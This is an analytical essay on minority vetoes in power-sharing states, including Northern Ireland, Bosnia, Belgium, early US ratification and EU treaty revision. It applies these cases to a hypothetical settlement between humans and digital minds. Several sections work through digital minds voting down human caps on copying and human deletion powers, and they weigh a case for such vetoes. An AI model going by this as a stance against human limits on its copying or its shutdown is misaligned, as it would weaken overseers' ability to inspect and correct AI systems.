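| Subjects that seem to involve communal interests | Petitions | Subjects that seem not to | Petitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 13 | Welfare reform | 19 |
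| Local government reform | 10 | Planning reform | 7 |
| Irish language | 9 | Same-sex marriage | 5 |
| Flags | 4 | Travellers' rights | 4 |
| Bill of Rights | 2 | Abortion | 2 |
| **Total** | **38** | **Total** | **37** |

The clearest misuse is on abortion, since plenty of nationalists oppose it too, and the DUP's former leader said that some nationalists had promised her their votes because of the party's position. Welfare reform is a less clear case. The paper defines vital interests to include jobs and housing, and a community with more poor members could reasonably see benefit cuts as a threat to its life chances. The list gives some support to Horowitz's prediction that politicians would stretch the idea of a vital interest, but it leaves out 84 of the 159 petitions, and a petition's subject is only rough evidence of the motive behind it.

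In January 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort and in the most exceptional circumstances. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties and a written explanation. Submitting one starts a 14-day period for considering the proposal, including any reports on equality and human rights. Nobody submitted a petition in the next two years, but that is too short a period to credit the reform for their absence, particularly since the Assembly then stopped working again. In June 2025 *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* still described the new requirements as untested.

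### Walking out of the executive

The Assembly stopped working because of a much stronger power than the petition, which blocks only one proposal at a time. The first minister and deputy first minister, one from each side, hold office jointly, so if either resigns, the other loses office too. The largest unionist or nationalist party can therefore bring down the executive and halt all business if its minister resigns and it refuses to nominate a replacement.

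Northern Ireland has had three long periods without a working executive:

- **2002 to 2007.** The British government suspended the institutions when allegations of an IRA spy ring made a unionist walkout likely.
- **2017 to 2020.** Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, walked out after a scandal over a costly heating subsidy.
- **2022 to February 2024.** The DUP walked out over trading rules that followed Britain's departure from the European Union.

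Together these took up nearly ten of the institutions' first 24 years. During that time, civil servants ran most services and British ministers took some of the decisions. Misuse of petitions probably added to the distrust that led to the walkouts, but reforming petitions did not prevent the walkout of 2022.

The same thing could happen under a dual-consent rule, which would govern changes to the settlement but not whether each side keeps doing its part. If digital minds ran the power grid and humans ran the chip factories, either side could bring society to a halt over a grievance unrelated to any amendment.

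Since the executive returned in 2024, the Assembly has used a different procedure for the post-Brexit trading rules. In December 2024, members voted 48 to 36 to keep them, without any unionist support. Under an arrangement between Britain and the EU, a simple majority was enough to keep the rules for four years, while cross-community support would have kept them for eight. A human–digital settlement could copy this for temporary measures, with those approved by both sides lasting longer than those passed by a pooled majority. It would be less suitable for basic rights, because a great many digital minds could be deleted during four years without a clause against deletion.

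### Bosnia's two vetoes

Bosnia's constitution gives one veto to its two main regions, or *entities* (the Federation and the mostly Serb Republika Srpska), and another to the three constituent peoples.

*Entity voting* applies in the 42-seat House of Representatives, where 28 members come from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. A proposal should ideally win at least a third of the votes from each entity. If it doesn't, the speakers have three days to find a compromise. If they fail, the proposal passes by a simple majority unless two-thirds of either entity's members vote against it. Ten members from Republika Srpska, under a quarter of the House, can therefore block a law on any subject without giving a reason.

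The *vital-interest veto* belongs to the House of Peoples, which has five Bosniac, five Croat and five Serb delegates. Three of the five delegates from one people can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of that people. The proposal then needs a majority in all three groups. If another group objects to the declaration, a commission of three delegates, one from each people, has five days to resolve the matter. If it fails, the matter goes to the Constitutional Court.

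Bosnian politicians have used entity voting much more often than the vital-interest veto. Haymond warns that a veto is open to abuse if its holders can define their own vital interests, but entity voting, the less restricted of Bosnia's vetoes, does not mention interests at all. It lets politicians block a law by voting no, which is simpler than making a public claim that others can challenge. According to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, Bosnian Serb parties have repeatedly used entity voting to weaken the central state and increase their own region's autonomy.

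Lijphart's argument that leaders will avoid deadlock fails for those parties, because deadlock is roughly what they want. Digital minds that hoped to leave the shared society, or humans who hoped to end it, would have the same reason to block everything.

The constitution has proved very hard to amend. In April 2006 a package of reforms to the presidency and parliament won 26 of the 42 votes in the House of Representatives, two short of the required two-thirds. Most Serb members supported it, and the decisive opposition came from Bosniac and Croat politicians. The overall threshold, rather than a communal veto, stopped the reform. Parliament has amended the constitution once, in 2009, to settle the status of the district of Brčko. Sixteen years after the European Court of Human Rights condemned the bar on "Others" in *Sejdić and Finci*, it was still in the text.

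An international official, the High Representative, can impose laws when Bosnia's politicians fail to agree. This power has kept the state running but has also made compromise less urgent. In February 2025 a state court sentenced Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison and a six-year ban from office for defying the High Representative. Republika Srpska's assembly responded by passing laws to bar the state's police and courts from its territory, and the Constitutional Court struck them down. Dodik lost his post in August, and voters elected an ally to replace him in November. His party had a powerful veto but still did not accept the state's other institutions. Bosnia's next general election was due in October 2026 under the same veto rules.

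### Why some cases worked better than others

Belgium has functioned best, while Cyprus broke down after little more than three years. Northern Ireland and Bosnia have alternated between working and stalling but have mostly stayed at peace. The table lists some differences that might explain this.

| Case | After a veto | Outside powers | How the basic settlement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A cabinet from both groups must look for an answer | None with a major role | Two-thirds overall, with separate majorities for special laws |
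| Cyprus, 1960–63 | No procedure, and some laws lapsed | Greece and Turkey, on opposite sides | Basic articles could not change |
| Northern Ireland | The old law stays | Britain and Ireland, often working together | Mainly through the British Parliament |
| Bosnia | The old law stays unless the High Representative acts | The High Representative and foreign governments | Two-thirds of the lower house, subject to both vetoes |

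The most plausible explanation is that vetoes work better when blocking also harms the side that blocks. A Belgian party that uses the alarm-bell procedure may bring down a government it belongs to. Bosnian Serb leaders who want a weaker state lose little by weakening it. But Belgium also has a strong party, the New Flemish Alliance, that would like the Belgian state to gradually disappear, and its leader became prime minister in 2025. Belgium may cope partly because Flemish nationalists can win more autonomy through lawful negotiation, so they have less to gain from sabotage.

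The absence of rival armies probably matters more than any detail of the voting rules. Belgium's communities had no armies. In Northern Ireland, the main armed groups had largely stopped fighting before power-sharing began, and the British and Irish governments both wanted power-sharing to last. Cyprus had two armed communities, each backed by a larger country. For humans and digital minds, the equivalent questions are who controls the weapons, power stations and off-switches, and whether anyone outside the settlement would help one side fight.

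These four cases are not strong evidence about cause and effect, because there are at least as many possible explanations, and these tend to occur together. Belgium is rich, had no recent civil war and has a cabinet with equal numbers from both groups, so we cannot tell from its record which of these made the difference. Countries also adopt vetoes because they are already divided, so comparing them with more united countries makes vetoes look worse than they are. Larger comparisons help only a little so far. *Safeguarding Democracy* observes that there has been little systematic evidence on whether power-sharing protects democracy, because most studies since Lijphart have examined whether it prevents renewed conflict.

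There is even less evidence about amending a founding settlement by separate consent. Cyprus never completed such an amendment while both communities were in the House, and Bosnia has completed only one. Northern Ireland's Assembly cannot amend the British law that created it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Belgium, which carried out six major state reforms between 1970 and 2014, several of them through laws that needed a majority in both language groups.

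In Belgium, two communities have repeatedly rewritten their shared institutions even though each has a veto. But most of those reforms moved powers from the centre to the regions and communities, so both sides could gain. A cut in the human share of resources would offer humans no such gain unless it was part of a package that gave them something in return.

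## Limiting and reviewing the use of a veto

Under a dual-consent rule, either side can refuse an amendment for any reason or none. Humans might vote down a fairer deletion review because they dislike digital minds, and digital minds might vote down a harmless change to extract money. Human power-sharing systems suggest four controls: limiting the veto to a fixed list of subjects, letting it delay an amendment but not block it, requiring the group to give reasons, and having an independent body, or *umpire*, decide whether the group has used its veto properly. Applying these controls to digital minds is again an inference.

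### A fixed list of vital interests

Kosovo's constitution lists eight kinds of law that affect minorities' vital interests, including laws on language, education, religious freedom and municipal boundaries. To pass one, the Assembly needs a majority of all members voting and a majority of those in seats reserved for minorities. Haymond points out that this veto applies automatically to everything on the list, so nobody has to invoke it. Limiting the veto to a list also stops a minority party from blocking a tax bill to win concessions on schools. Haymond found little information on how Kosovo's veto has worked and took this as a sign that nobody abuses it, but a lack of information is weak evidence.

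The majority can evade a list of subjects open to veto by doing harm through a subject that isn't on it. McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, gives the example of the A5, a main road in Northern Ireland. Most lists would leave out roads, but the A5 became a question of national identity because the project would improve the link between Derry and Dublin. The veto-holder can also evade a list by reading its headings too broadly, for example by counting the budget for school buses as "education".

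McCulloch also worries about who writes the list, since the strongest party at the negotiations may include its own concerns and leave out those of smaller groups. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, a June 2025 paper by Ian O'Flynn and Russell, adds that each party has a reason to demand the longest list it can get. Some of the listed interests will later change, but constitutions are hard to amend.

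These problems would be worse for digital minds, because nobody yet knows what they will care about. The founders might list deletion and copying but overlook memory editing. Adding it later would require the consent of humans, some of whom might profit from the omission. A list therefore works better as a minimum, with a way for either side to claim a vital interest that the founders missed.

### A veto that only delays

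Haymond distinguishes a direct veto, which defeats a proposal, from a delaying veto such as Belgium's alarm bell procedure, which suspends it while the groups negotiate. A delaying veto prevents a majority from rushing a law through but can't cause permanent deadlock.

The majority can evade a delaying veto by waiting. Humans with a tenth of the votes and no equivalent of Belgium's shared cabinet would still lose, only a month later. A delay would also burden fast digital minds much more than humans.

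A veto-holder can misuse a power of delay by suspending an urgent measure until it is useless, or by suspending one bill after another. Belgium limits this a little by letting each language group use the alarm-bell procedure, which suspends a bill, only once on the same bill. Even without misuse, a power only to delay an amendment does not amount to a right of consent, because the amendment can still pass without that side's agreement.

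### A duty to give reasons

McCulloch would let groups decide what is vital, as long as they explain what harm they fear and a veto requires enough signatures that parties must cooperate to use it. By McCulloch's count, about 70% of the subjects of Northern Ireland's petitions between 2011 and 2016 would have fitted an ordinary list of vital interests anyway. Having to give reasons discourages vetoes that would be embarrassing to defend and helps the other side see what to fix. For example, if digital minds say they oppose a copying limit because it would stop them from replacing those they lose, humans can exempt replacements.

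The obvious way to evade a duty to explain a veto is to give a respectable reason that isn't the real one. AI systems could write any number of such reasons for either side. McCulloch noted that the Northern Irish parties had agreed to state their grounds but had not settled who would assess those grounds.

A veto under a dual-consent rule is also hard to review because it belongs to voters rather than to a single party. If 40 billion digital minds vote no in a secret ballot, they may have hundreds of different reasons and no duty to reveal any. Each constituency could elect delegates to publish the case against an amendment before the vote, and an umpire would then judge that case rather than the voters' private motives.

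### The test of public reason

O'Flynn and Russell argue that a group's own view of its vital interests cannot by itself justify a veto, because a veto blocks a decision for everyone. They hold that a veto over something trivial is never justified. The group may judge how much an interest matters to it, but it must also defend the veto in terms that anyone committed to using vetoes fairly should accept.

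This is a test of *public reason*, an idea O'Flynn and Russell take from Rawls. Reasons based on equality, freedom or the rule of law can pass it, but not reasons that depend on one group's religion. They reject a looser version, in which each group supports a law for its own private reasons, because those reasons are often part of the conflict in divided societies.

People disagree about what equality requires, so O'Flynn and Russell suggest using human rights law to make the test more specific. In their example, a bill would let local councils allocate social housing. One community remembers local discrimination and tries to veto the bill. The relevant treaty protects the right to adequate housing, and a UN committee has explained that this includes secure tenure and affordable rent. But the committee does not specify which level of government should allocate homes, so the bill is compatible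 with the treaty and the veto fails.

O'Flynn and Russell accept that the community's fear may still prove correct, but reply that nobody could have known this when the community used its veto, and that even a law that respects human rights cannot prevent later violations. This reply is reasonable for housing, where a family that suffers discrimination can go to court and may get a home. It is much weaker for deletion, because a permanently deleted mind cannot sue. For irreversible harms, the test should count a serious risk as well as a proven violation.

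O'Flynn and Russell also consider who should apply the test. Courts could do it, but judges who settle political disputes come to look political, which can damage the courts' other work. An equality or human rights commission may therefore do better in some respects. Its findings are not normally binding, which protects it from the charge of meddling in politics but also lets a determined party ignore it. They think a commission with a reputation for fairness would be hard to ignore once it had published its findings.

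### Three ways to agree and four stages of review

Public reason settles only the easier disputes, in which one side has no acceptable reason at all. When both sides have good reasons, an umpire needs something more. Levy and O'Flynn (2025), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, describe three forms of agreement that it could encourage:

- **Public reason.** The parties rely on principles they share.
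- **Integrative accommodation.** The parties look behind their demands for a solution that gives each what it most needs. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt and Israel both demanded control over the Sinai. Egypt mainly wanted its historic land back and Israel mainly wanted security, so Egypt got the Sinai and large parts of it were demilitarised.
- **Deliberative negotiation.** The interests really do conflict, so both parties give something up. They share information and look for terms that each can regard as fair, instead of using whatever power they have to get the best deal.

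To make these usable, Levy and O'Flynn borrow *proportionality review*, a method courts in many countries use to decide whether a law limits a right too much. They match each stage of the review to one or more forms of agreement.

| Stage | What the umpire asks | Form of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Is the purpose legitimate? | Public reason |
| Suitability | Is the measure likely to achieve that purpose? | Public reason |
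| Necessity | Would something less burdensome work as well? | Public reason and integrative accommodation |
| Balance | Do the benefits justify the burdens? | Deliberative negotiation |

Suitability and necessity are partly tests of public reason because a measure that does not fit its stated purpose, or goes well beyond it, may have a hidden purpose. To test necessity, the umpire must also look for alternatives that would suit both sides. In *Ford v Quebec*, for example, Canada's Supreme Court accepted that protecting French was a serious aim and that Quebec's law on commercial signs would help, but it ruled against the law because it restricted expression more than that aim required.

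In an ordinary rights case, only the government has to justify itself. Levy and O'Flynn would require both parties to justify themselves, because either the proposal or the veto might be unfair. The umpire could then uphold or reject the veto. Over time, its published reasons would help the parties predict which vetoes it would uphold.

### A digital veto of a cap on copying

Suppose the example settlement allows up to 200 billion digital minds. There are now 72 billion, and that number is on course to double within a year, but inspectors can check only 20 billion new minds a year for dangerous flaws. Humans vote to lower the cap to 80 billion, but 60% of digital minds vote against the change. An umpire reviews both the proposed cap and the veto.

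**Aim.** Humans want someone to inspect every new mind. Digital minds can accept this aim because a dangerous system could harm them too. Keeping digital minds few and weak would not be a legitimate aim. The digital delegates argue that their constituents reproduce and replace those they lose by copying, and this aim is also legitimate. A developer's wish to sell more copies would not count as an interest of digital minds.

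**Suitability.** Without the new cap, inspectors would miss 52 billion of next year's 72 billion new minds. The cap would work because it would leave only 8 billion to inspect, fewer than the 20 billion that inspectors can check. The veto also serves its purpose of preserving the freedom to copy.

**Necessity.** The lower cap is stricter than necessary. An annual limit of 20 billion new minds would let inspectors check all of them and still allow the digital population to grow to 92 billion in the first year. Like the Sinai agreement, the annual limit would give each side what it mainly wanted. The umpire upholds the veto and recommends the annual limit, which the two sides can vote on as a new amendment.

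**Balance.** The umpire reaches this stage only if no such alternative exists. Suppose that having more than 80 billion digital minds would cause blackouts in human hospitals. Human deaths would probably outweigh a delay in copying, so the umpire might reject the veto, provided that digital minds could still replace those they lost and that the cap would end when new power stations opened. If the shortage only made electricity slightly more expensive, the veto should stand.

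### A human veto of stronger protection against deletion

Suppose digital minds propose to ban all permanent deletion, and humans vote no. Under the ban, the authorities could still suspend a dangerous system, but they would have to keep its file.

The digital side's aim of surviving and the human side's aim of staying safe from dangerous systems are both plainly legitimate. Humans who have signed a settlement that treats digital minds as members cannot fairly dismiss all of them as having no interests worth protecting, though some systems might in fact have none.

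Suitability depends on whether deleting a system prevents harm that suspending it would not. A suspended system can't attack anyone, so the remaining danger is that someone will steal the file and restart it. If the evidence shows that this could happen, the human veto passes the suitability test.

At the necessity stage, the umpire might find that sealed storage, with keys held by both sides, would remove nearly all the risk. It would then reject the human veto of an amendment that included such storage. If the amendment provided no secure storage, or made suspension slow, humans would have good reason to refuse it.

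If storage can never be fully secure, the umpire has to weigh the risk of theft against the deletions. That risk depends heavily on how many files are stored. With a billion files, a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone will steal and restart any given file means about 1,000 restarts a year. The umpire might then uphold the human veto for the most dangerous systems, reject it for the rest, and ask both sides to vote on a narrower ban.

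If the umpire could only remove a veto and send the amendment to an ordinary majority vote, as O'Flynn and Russell propose for ordinary decisions, review would limit only the human veto. Digital minds have 90% of the votes, so once the umpire rejected the human veto, they could pass the deletion ban without any human support. But if the umpire rejected the digital veto, the 43.2 billion digital minds who opposed the copying cap would be a majority of all 80 billion voters and would defeat the cap again. To treat the sides equally, the settlement would have to count a side whose veto failed as having consented, or make that side vote again after reading the umpire's findings. The second option is milder and leaves the final decision with the voters.

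### Standards written for humans

O'Flynn and Russell rely on human rights law partly because the groups in a dispute cannot rewrite it to suit themselves. But the people who drafted that law were thinking only of humans. It has no rules on copying a mind, merging two minds or storing one indefinitely, and in the housing example, the veto failed because the law does not specify who should allocate homes. If an umpire applied the same method to digital minds, most digital vetoes would fail because no treaty mentioned the interest at stake, while most human vetoes would be more likely to succeed.

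An umpire could reason by analogy, treating deletion like killing and copying like having children. The first comparison is fairly close if the mind has interests and no other copy exists. The second is weaker, since no human can have 72 billion adult children in a year. It would be safer for the founders to write a bill of rights for both kinds of mind, which the umpire would apply and neither side could change alone. The founders would overlook some interests, as they would with a list of vetoes, but a general right not to suffer serious harm could cover more of what they missed.

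The evidence would also be harder to assess. Levy and O'Flynn want the umpire to hear directly from members of the group, because they know best what is vital to them. But a developer might have trained a digital witness to want more copies of itself, or to say that it doesn't mind deletion. If a billion copies of that witness said the same thing, their testimony would add little to that of one. Agreement among minds built differently by different developers would be better evidence, though the developers might share a commercial interest in the answer.

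When the evidence remains unclear, the umpire could risk whichever mistake is easier to correct. This would favour humans in the copying example, because they can lift a temporary cap later, but nobody can undo a population boom without harming the minds it created. It would favour digital minds in the deletion example, because the authorities can restart a suspended mind but can't bring back one they have permanently deleted.

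### Whether review weakens the protection

A group usually demands a veto because it doesn't trust others to judge its interests, and review gives that judgement back to others. *Reform of a constitutional fundamental* (2025) raises a related objection about Northern Ireland, that the principle of cross-community consent loses some of its power to bring about reform when judges decide disputes over it.

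O'Flynn and Russell reply that each community still decides what is vital to it, and that the umpire considers only whether the veto is fair to everyone else. Levy and O'Flynn add that the umpire should mainly help the parties negotiate, and should rely on their view of how much each interest matters. But they accept that the umpire must have the final word, so a side could lose even if it truthfully explained that an interest was vital.

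These replies are more convincing for ordinary laws than for constitutional amendments, because a government can keep working without an amendment but not without a budget. The case for a binding umpire is therefore weaker under a dual-consent rule. For the most basic protections, such as those against deletion and the loss of all resources, an umpire should publish findings but have no power to override the vote. Binding review is easier to defend for less important shared matters.

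The other main objection is that an umpire may lack the standing to overrule anybody. Levy and O'Flynn acknowledge the danger that an umpire will substitute its own values for the parties', but they think the fault then lies with the judge rather than the method. They recommend using a commission or a *mini-public*, a small panel of ordinary citizens, instead of a court. Either could represent more groups and include outside experts, and the rule of law would suffer less if people lost trust in it than if they lost trust in a court.

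A court's ruling may achieve little without that trust, as happened in Bosnia. McCulloch reports that between 1996 and 2013 Bosnia's Constitutional Court reviewed nine vital-interest vetoes and found a real threat to a vital interest in four, which suggests it did not simply approve every claim. In 2015, in a different kind of case, the court ruled that Republika Srpska's national holiday discriminated against non-Serbs. The region held a referendum on the ruling in September 2016, and 99.8% of voters supported defying it. Schwartz reports in *International Judges on Constitutional Courts* that the region kept celebrating the holiday.

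### Who should sit on the panel

Bosnia's constitutional court has two Bosniak, two Croat and two Serb judges, along with three foreign judges who are supposed to provide balance. Schwartz and Murchison (2016), in *Judicial impartiality and independence in divided societies*, studied its split decisions in constitutional disputes brought by politicians and found that the local judges divided along ethnic lines. Schwartz estimates that a judge was 63 to 67 percentage points more likely to find a violation if the challenger came from the judge's own group. Judges with secure appointments until the age of 70 were no less partisan than those with five-year terms, and ethnic background seemed to matter more the longer a judge served.

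The foreign judges did better, but not well enough to win everyone's trust. Schwartz examined 93 of their votes and found no statistically significant bias for or against any group, although a sample that small might not reveal a moderate bias. In the court's early years, their votes were still closer to those of the Bosniak judges than to the middle. Schwartz also blames them for supporting rulings that the court could not enforce, perhaps because outsiders are worse at predicting how local politicians will react. Išeric (2023), in *Constitutional Court in Transition*, describes renewed attempts to replace them with local judges, but thinks the country is too divided to agree on the necessary amendment.

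Humans and digital minds may have no outsiders to appoint as judges, because everyone available would be one or the other. An emulated human would have some experience of both lives, but humans might not trust someone who now depends on computer hardware. North Macedonia uses its smaller minorities as a middle group. When parties there disagree about whether the minority veto applies to a law, a committee of seven Macedonians, seven Albanians and five members of smaller minorities decides by majority. If the two large groups oppose each other, either one needs three of the other five votes to win. A society with only two constituencies has no such middle group, unless it gives seats to borderline voters who could belong on either roll. There might be very few of them, and both sides would try hard to win them over.

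That leaves an evenly split panel, like the one suggested for classifying amendments, here with four human and four digital judges. If all eight support their own side, every case ends in a tie, and the rule for ties decides the outcome. It is safer for a tie to uphold the veto, because the panel then has no effect but both sides keep their veto. If a tie defeated the veto, every veto would fail and neither side would have any protection.

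Review could still help under that rule if judges sometimes voted against their own side. Suppose digital minds use their veto unreasonably, all four human judges vote to reject it, and each digital judge has an independent 20% chance of agreeing with them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If each has only a 5% chance, it falls to about 19%. If the four digital judges are copies that always vote alike, the chance is the same as for a single judge, 20% or 5%. The settlement should therefore require digital judges who don't share a developer and weren't recently copied from the same original.

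The method of appointment could also make independent judges more likely. Humans and digital minds might each nominate ten of their own, and the other side could strike out six. Each side would remove the candidates it thought least fair, but it might also remove its opponents' most capable advocates, which could leave a panel of judges whom nobody greatly feared or respected.

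## Planning for one side's refusal

Even with a fair review panel, one side will sometimes legitimately refuse an amendment, so the settlement needs a rule for what happens next. The United States in the 1780s gave every state a veto over changes to its founding terms, as the European Union does today, and both found ways around refusals. Their experience supports only limited inferences about humans and digital minds, because most of these methods depend on having more than two members.

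### How single states blocked the import duties

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, came into force in March 1781. Amending them required the agreement of Congress and every state legislature. Congress could not tax, only ask the thirteen states for money, and they increasingly ignored its requests. According to Johnson's *Impost Begat Convention*, the request of 1786 raised nothing from any state, although Congress owed money to Dutch lenders whom it expected to need in the next war.

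Congress had asked the states in February 1781 for power to collect a 5% duty on imports, which would have given it an income of its own. The Articles took effect a few weeks later. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024) explains that once they did, the request became an amendment that needed the consent of all thirteen states. By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island had not agreed, and it refused in November. Some Rhode Islanders feared that a Congress with its own income would stop depending on the states. Others did not want to pay the full value of war debts that speculators had bought cheaply. In December Virginia withdrew its consent.

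Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty that would end after 25 years and collectors appointed by the states. New York, which had accepted the earlier proposal while British troops occupied its port, now collected import duties itself. Johnson reports that these duties supplied between a third and over half of the state's revenue. Part of that came from people in New Jersey and Connecticut who bought goods landed in New York. The state offered to consent if it could pay Congress in New York's own paper money, which was useless for paying the Dutch. Congress treated this as a refusal, and the second proposal failed.

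The unanimity rule gave the same veto to Rhode Island, which was partly defending its independence, and to New York, which was defending income it took from its neighbours. Johnson thinks the Articles would have survived with minor changes if Congress had won its import duty. If so, the vetoes that protected the states' independence helped create a much stronger national government.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

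The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a new constitution and a new rule for adopting it. Once special conventions in nine states had ratified the constitution, it would take effect among those nine. This rule conflicted with the Articles of Confederation, and opponents called it illegal.

James Madison replied in *Federalist No. 40* (The Great Thinkers) that it was absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve, and that Rhode Island's refusal had let a majority within one sixtieth of the population defeat the other fifty-nine sixtieths. In *Federalist 43* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024), he added two legal arguments. The first was necessity, because political institutions exist for the safety and happiness of society and must give way to them. The second treated the Articles as a treaty, so that if one state broke any part, the others could declare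 the whole void. He also noted that the states likely to complain had themselves broken many parts of the Articles.

Both arguments would be dangerous in a human–digital settlement. Judges in Cyprus used necessity to justify changing a constitution without one of its two communities. The argument from breach could do even more harm, because there will always be some breach to cite. If a human official deleted one digital mind without a review, digital minds could declare the entire settlement void, including the human tenth. The drafter should state that a breach gives the injured side a remedy in court but does not release it from its own duties.

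The nine-state rule also changed the effect of a refusal. Under the Articles, Rhode Island's refusal kept all thirteen states on the old terms, but under the new rule it left Rhode Island outside a union that everyone else had joined. In Graber and Rappaport's *Article VII*, Graber argues that the rule was designed this way to encourage states to ratify early and to stop latecomers from demanding better terms.

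Rhode Island held out for almost two more years. Its voters had rejected the constitution by 2,714 to 238 in March 1788, though supporters in the two main towns boycotted the vote. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) attributes much of the delay to the governing party's plan to pay off the state's war debt in depreciated paper money, a plan the new constitution threatened. The state had paid off the debt by September 1789. On 18 May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to ban trade with Rhode Island, and eleven days later the state's convention ratified the constitution by 34 votes to 32.

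Graber and Rappaport disagree about whether this produced a better constitution. Rappaport argues that needing nine states forced the constitution's supporters to promise a Bill of Rights. Graber replies that once several states had ratified, the rest were mainly deciding whether they could manage if left out, so their consent was weak evidence that they liked the terms. Rhode Island's final vote fits Graber's account better. Similarly, if a digital majority voted yes because humans had threatened to cut off its electricity, its consent would be weak evidence that it liked the amendment.

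### How the European Union changes its treaties

The EU's founding treaties serve as its constitution, and Article 48 of the *Treaty on European Union* contains the rules for changing them. EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties* summarises three procedures.

| Procedure | What it can change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision | Any part of the treaties | All 27 governments, then every member state by its own ratification rules |
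| Simplified revision | Rules on the EU's internal policies, without giving the EU new powers | All 27 heads of state or government, then every member state |
| General *passerelle* ("footbridge") clause | Whether governments decide a subject by unanimity or by majority, except in defence and military matters | All 27 heads of state or government and most members of the European Parliament, with no national parliament objecting within six months |

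The European Union's ordinary procedure for revising its treaties normally starts with a convention of national and European politicians. Simplified revision needs no convention, and governments used it to give their permanent rescue fund for euro countries a basis in the treaties. But all three of the EU's revision procedures need unanimity at some stage, so any government can block a change that would remove its veto.

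Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* has one provision for when a state has difficulty ratifying an amendment. If four-fifths of the members (22 of 27) have ratified it two years after signing, the heads of state or government must take up the matter, but the treaty gives them no power to proceed without the remaining states.

### The votes of 2005, 2008 and 2009

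In October 2004, the 25 EU member states signed a treaty to replace the EU's existing treaties with a single constitution. On 29 May 2005, 54.7% of French voters rejected it, and 61.5% of Dutch voters did the same three days later. Voters in Spain and Luxembourg approved it in referendums, but the two refusals were enough to stop it from taking effect.

Governments then moved most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, which they signed in December 2007. The new treaty amended the old ones instead of replacing them and dropped symbols such as the flag and anthem. This time France and the Netherlands ratified through their parliaments, which critics saw as ignoring the voters. In France, at least, Nicolas Sarkozy had won the presidency in 2007 after openly campaigning for a shorter treaty without a referendum, though people who voted for him may have had other reasons.

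Ireland alone put Lisbon to its voters. On 12 June 2008, 53.4% voted no on a turnout of 53%. About 862,000 no votes had stopped a treaty for almost 500 million people. The other governments did not reopen the text, because every state that had already ratified might have had to do so again. They asked what had worried Irish voters and gave assurances:

- Every country would keep its own member of the European Commission, whose size Lisbon would otherwise have reduced.
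- The treaty would not affect Ireland's tax rates, its military neutrality or its law on abortion.

On 2 October 2009, 67.1% voted yes on a turnout of 59%. The assurances may have persuaded some of them, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of the financial crisis, which had hit Ireland hard between the votes and made isolation look riskier.

A second vote can be a fair response to a refusal if something relevant has changed. It can also wear voters down, especially as governments rarely repeat a vote they have won. Digital minds would add a further problem because their electorate could change greatly between votes. The Irish votes were nearly sixteen months apart. If the digital population doubled every year and nobody died, about 60% of the digital voters after a gap of that length would not have existed at the time of the first vote. The settlement could allow one repeat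 vote, after the two sides had published what had changed, and restrict the digital roll to minds eligible the first time.

### Trading a veto for something else

Treaty amendments are rare. Most complaints about EU vetoes concern ordinary decisions, especially on foreign policy and tax, where the treaties require all 27 governments to agree. These decisions recur often, so a government can use its veto to obtain something unrelated, which negotiators call *issue linkage*.

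Holding out works when refusal harms the holdout much less than it harms the others, and the others have something the holdout wants. In late 2022 Hungary blocked an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies while the EU was deciding how much of Hungary's funding to freeze over corruption. The other governments reduced the proposed freeze from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion and approved Hungary's plan for spending pandemic recovery money, and Hungary lifted both vetoes. Most of the freeze still went ahead, so Euronews overstated this case when it reported in 2023 that Hungary's vetoes ended only after others met its demands in full.

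A year later, the European Commission released about €10 billion of frozen funds the day before leaders were due to decide on opening membership talks with Ukraine. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, left the room and let the others agree without him. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, but the European Parliament challenged the release in court. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) calls the release the most notable concession Hungary extracted in exchange for its consent.

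Like Hungary, Cyprus has done this. In September 2020 it held up sanctions on Belarus because of a separate dispute with Turkey.

Linkage is harder to condemn in a human–digital settlement, because a package that trades a smaller human share for shorter deletion reviews can help both sides. Such a package differs from a holdout's demand partly because both changes would be on the ballot, so each side could judge the whole exchange. A holdout often demands something off the ballot, such as a payment to the politicians who control the vote. The drafter could require both sides to publish every concession connected with an amendment and include it in the text. This would not stop a side from demanding too much, but it would make secret payments unlawful.

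### Four ways round a refusal in the EU

**A separate treaty.** In December 2011 the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused to support new EU treaty rules on government deficits without protections for London's financial industry. In March 2012 every EU government except Britain and the Czech Republic, 25 of the 27, signed a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact. The treaty needed ratification by only twelve of the seventeen euro countries to take effect, so no single state could block it. The signatories also discouraged refusal by denying new loans from the eurozone's rescue fund to any euro country that failed to ratify.

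If EU members cannot all agree on a measure in a reasonable time, **enhanced cooperation** lets at least nine of them use the EU's institutions to adopt one that binds only themselves. When Spain and Italy objected to the languages chosen for a common European patent, the other 25 members at the time went ahead. The EU's highest court rejected a challenge from both countries in 2013. Enhanced cooperation is much less useful in foreign policy, because starting it there requires unanimity.

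A government that dislikes an EU foreign-policy decision can abstain instead of blocking it. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) quotes the rule that a member that abstains with a formal statement need not apply the decision but "shall accept that the decision commits the Union". The decision fails if the members who do this make up at least a third of the states and at least a third of the population. Cyprus used the procedure in 2008 to avoid blocking an EU mission to Kosovo. Abstention helps only when the reluctant partner is willing to let the decision go ahead.

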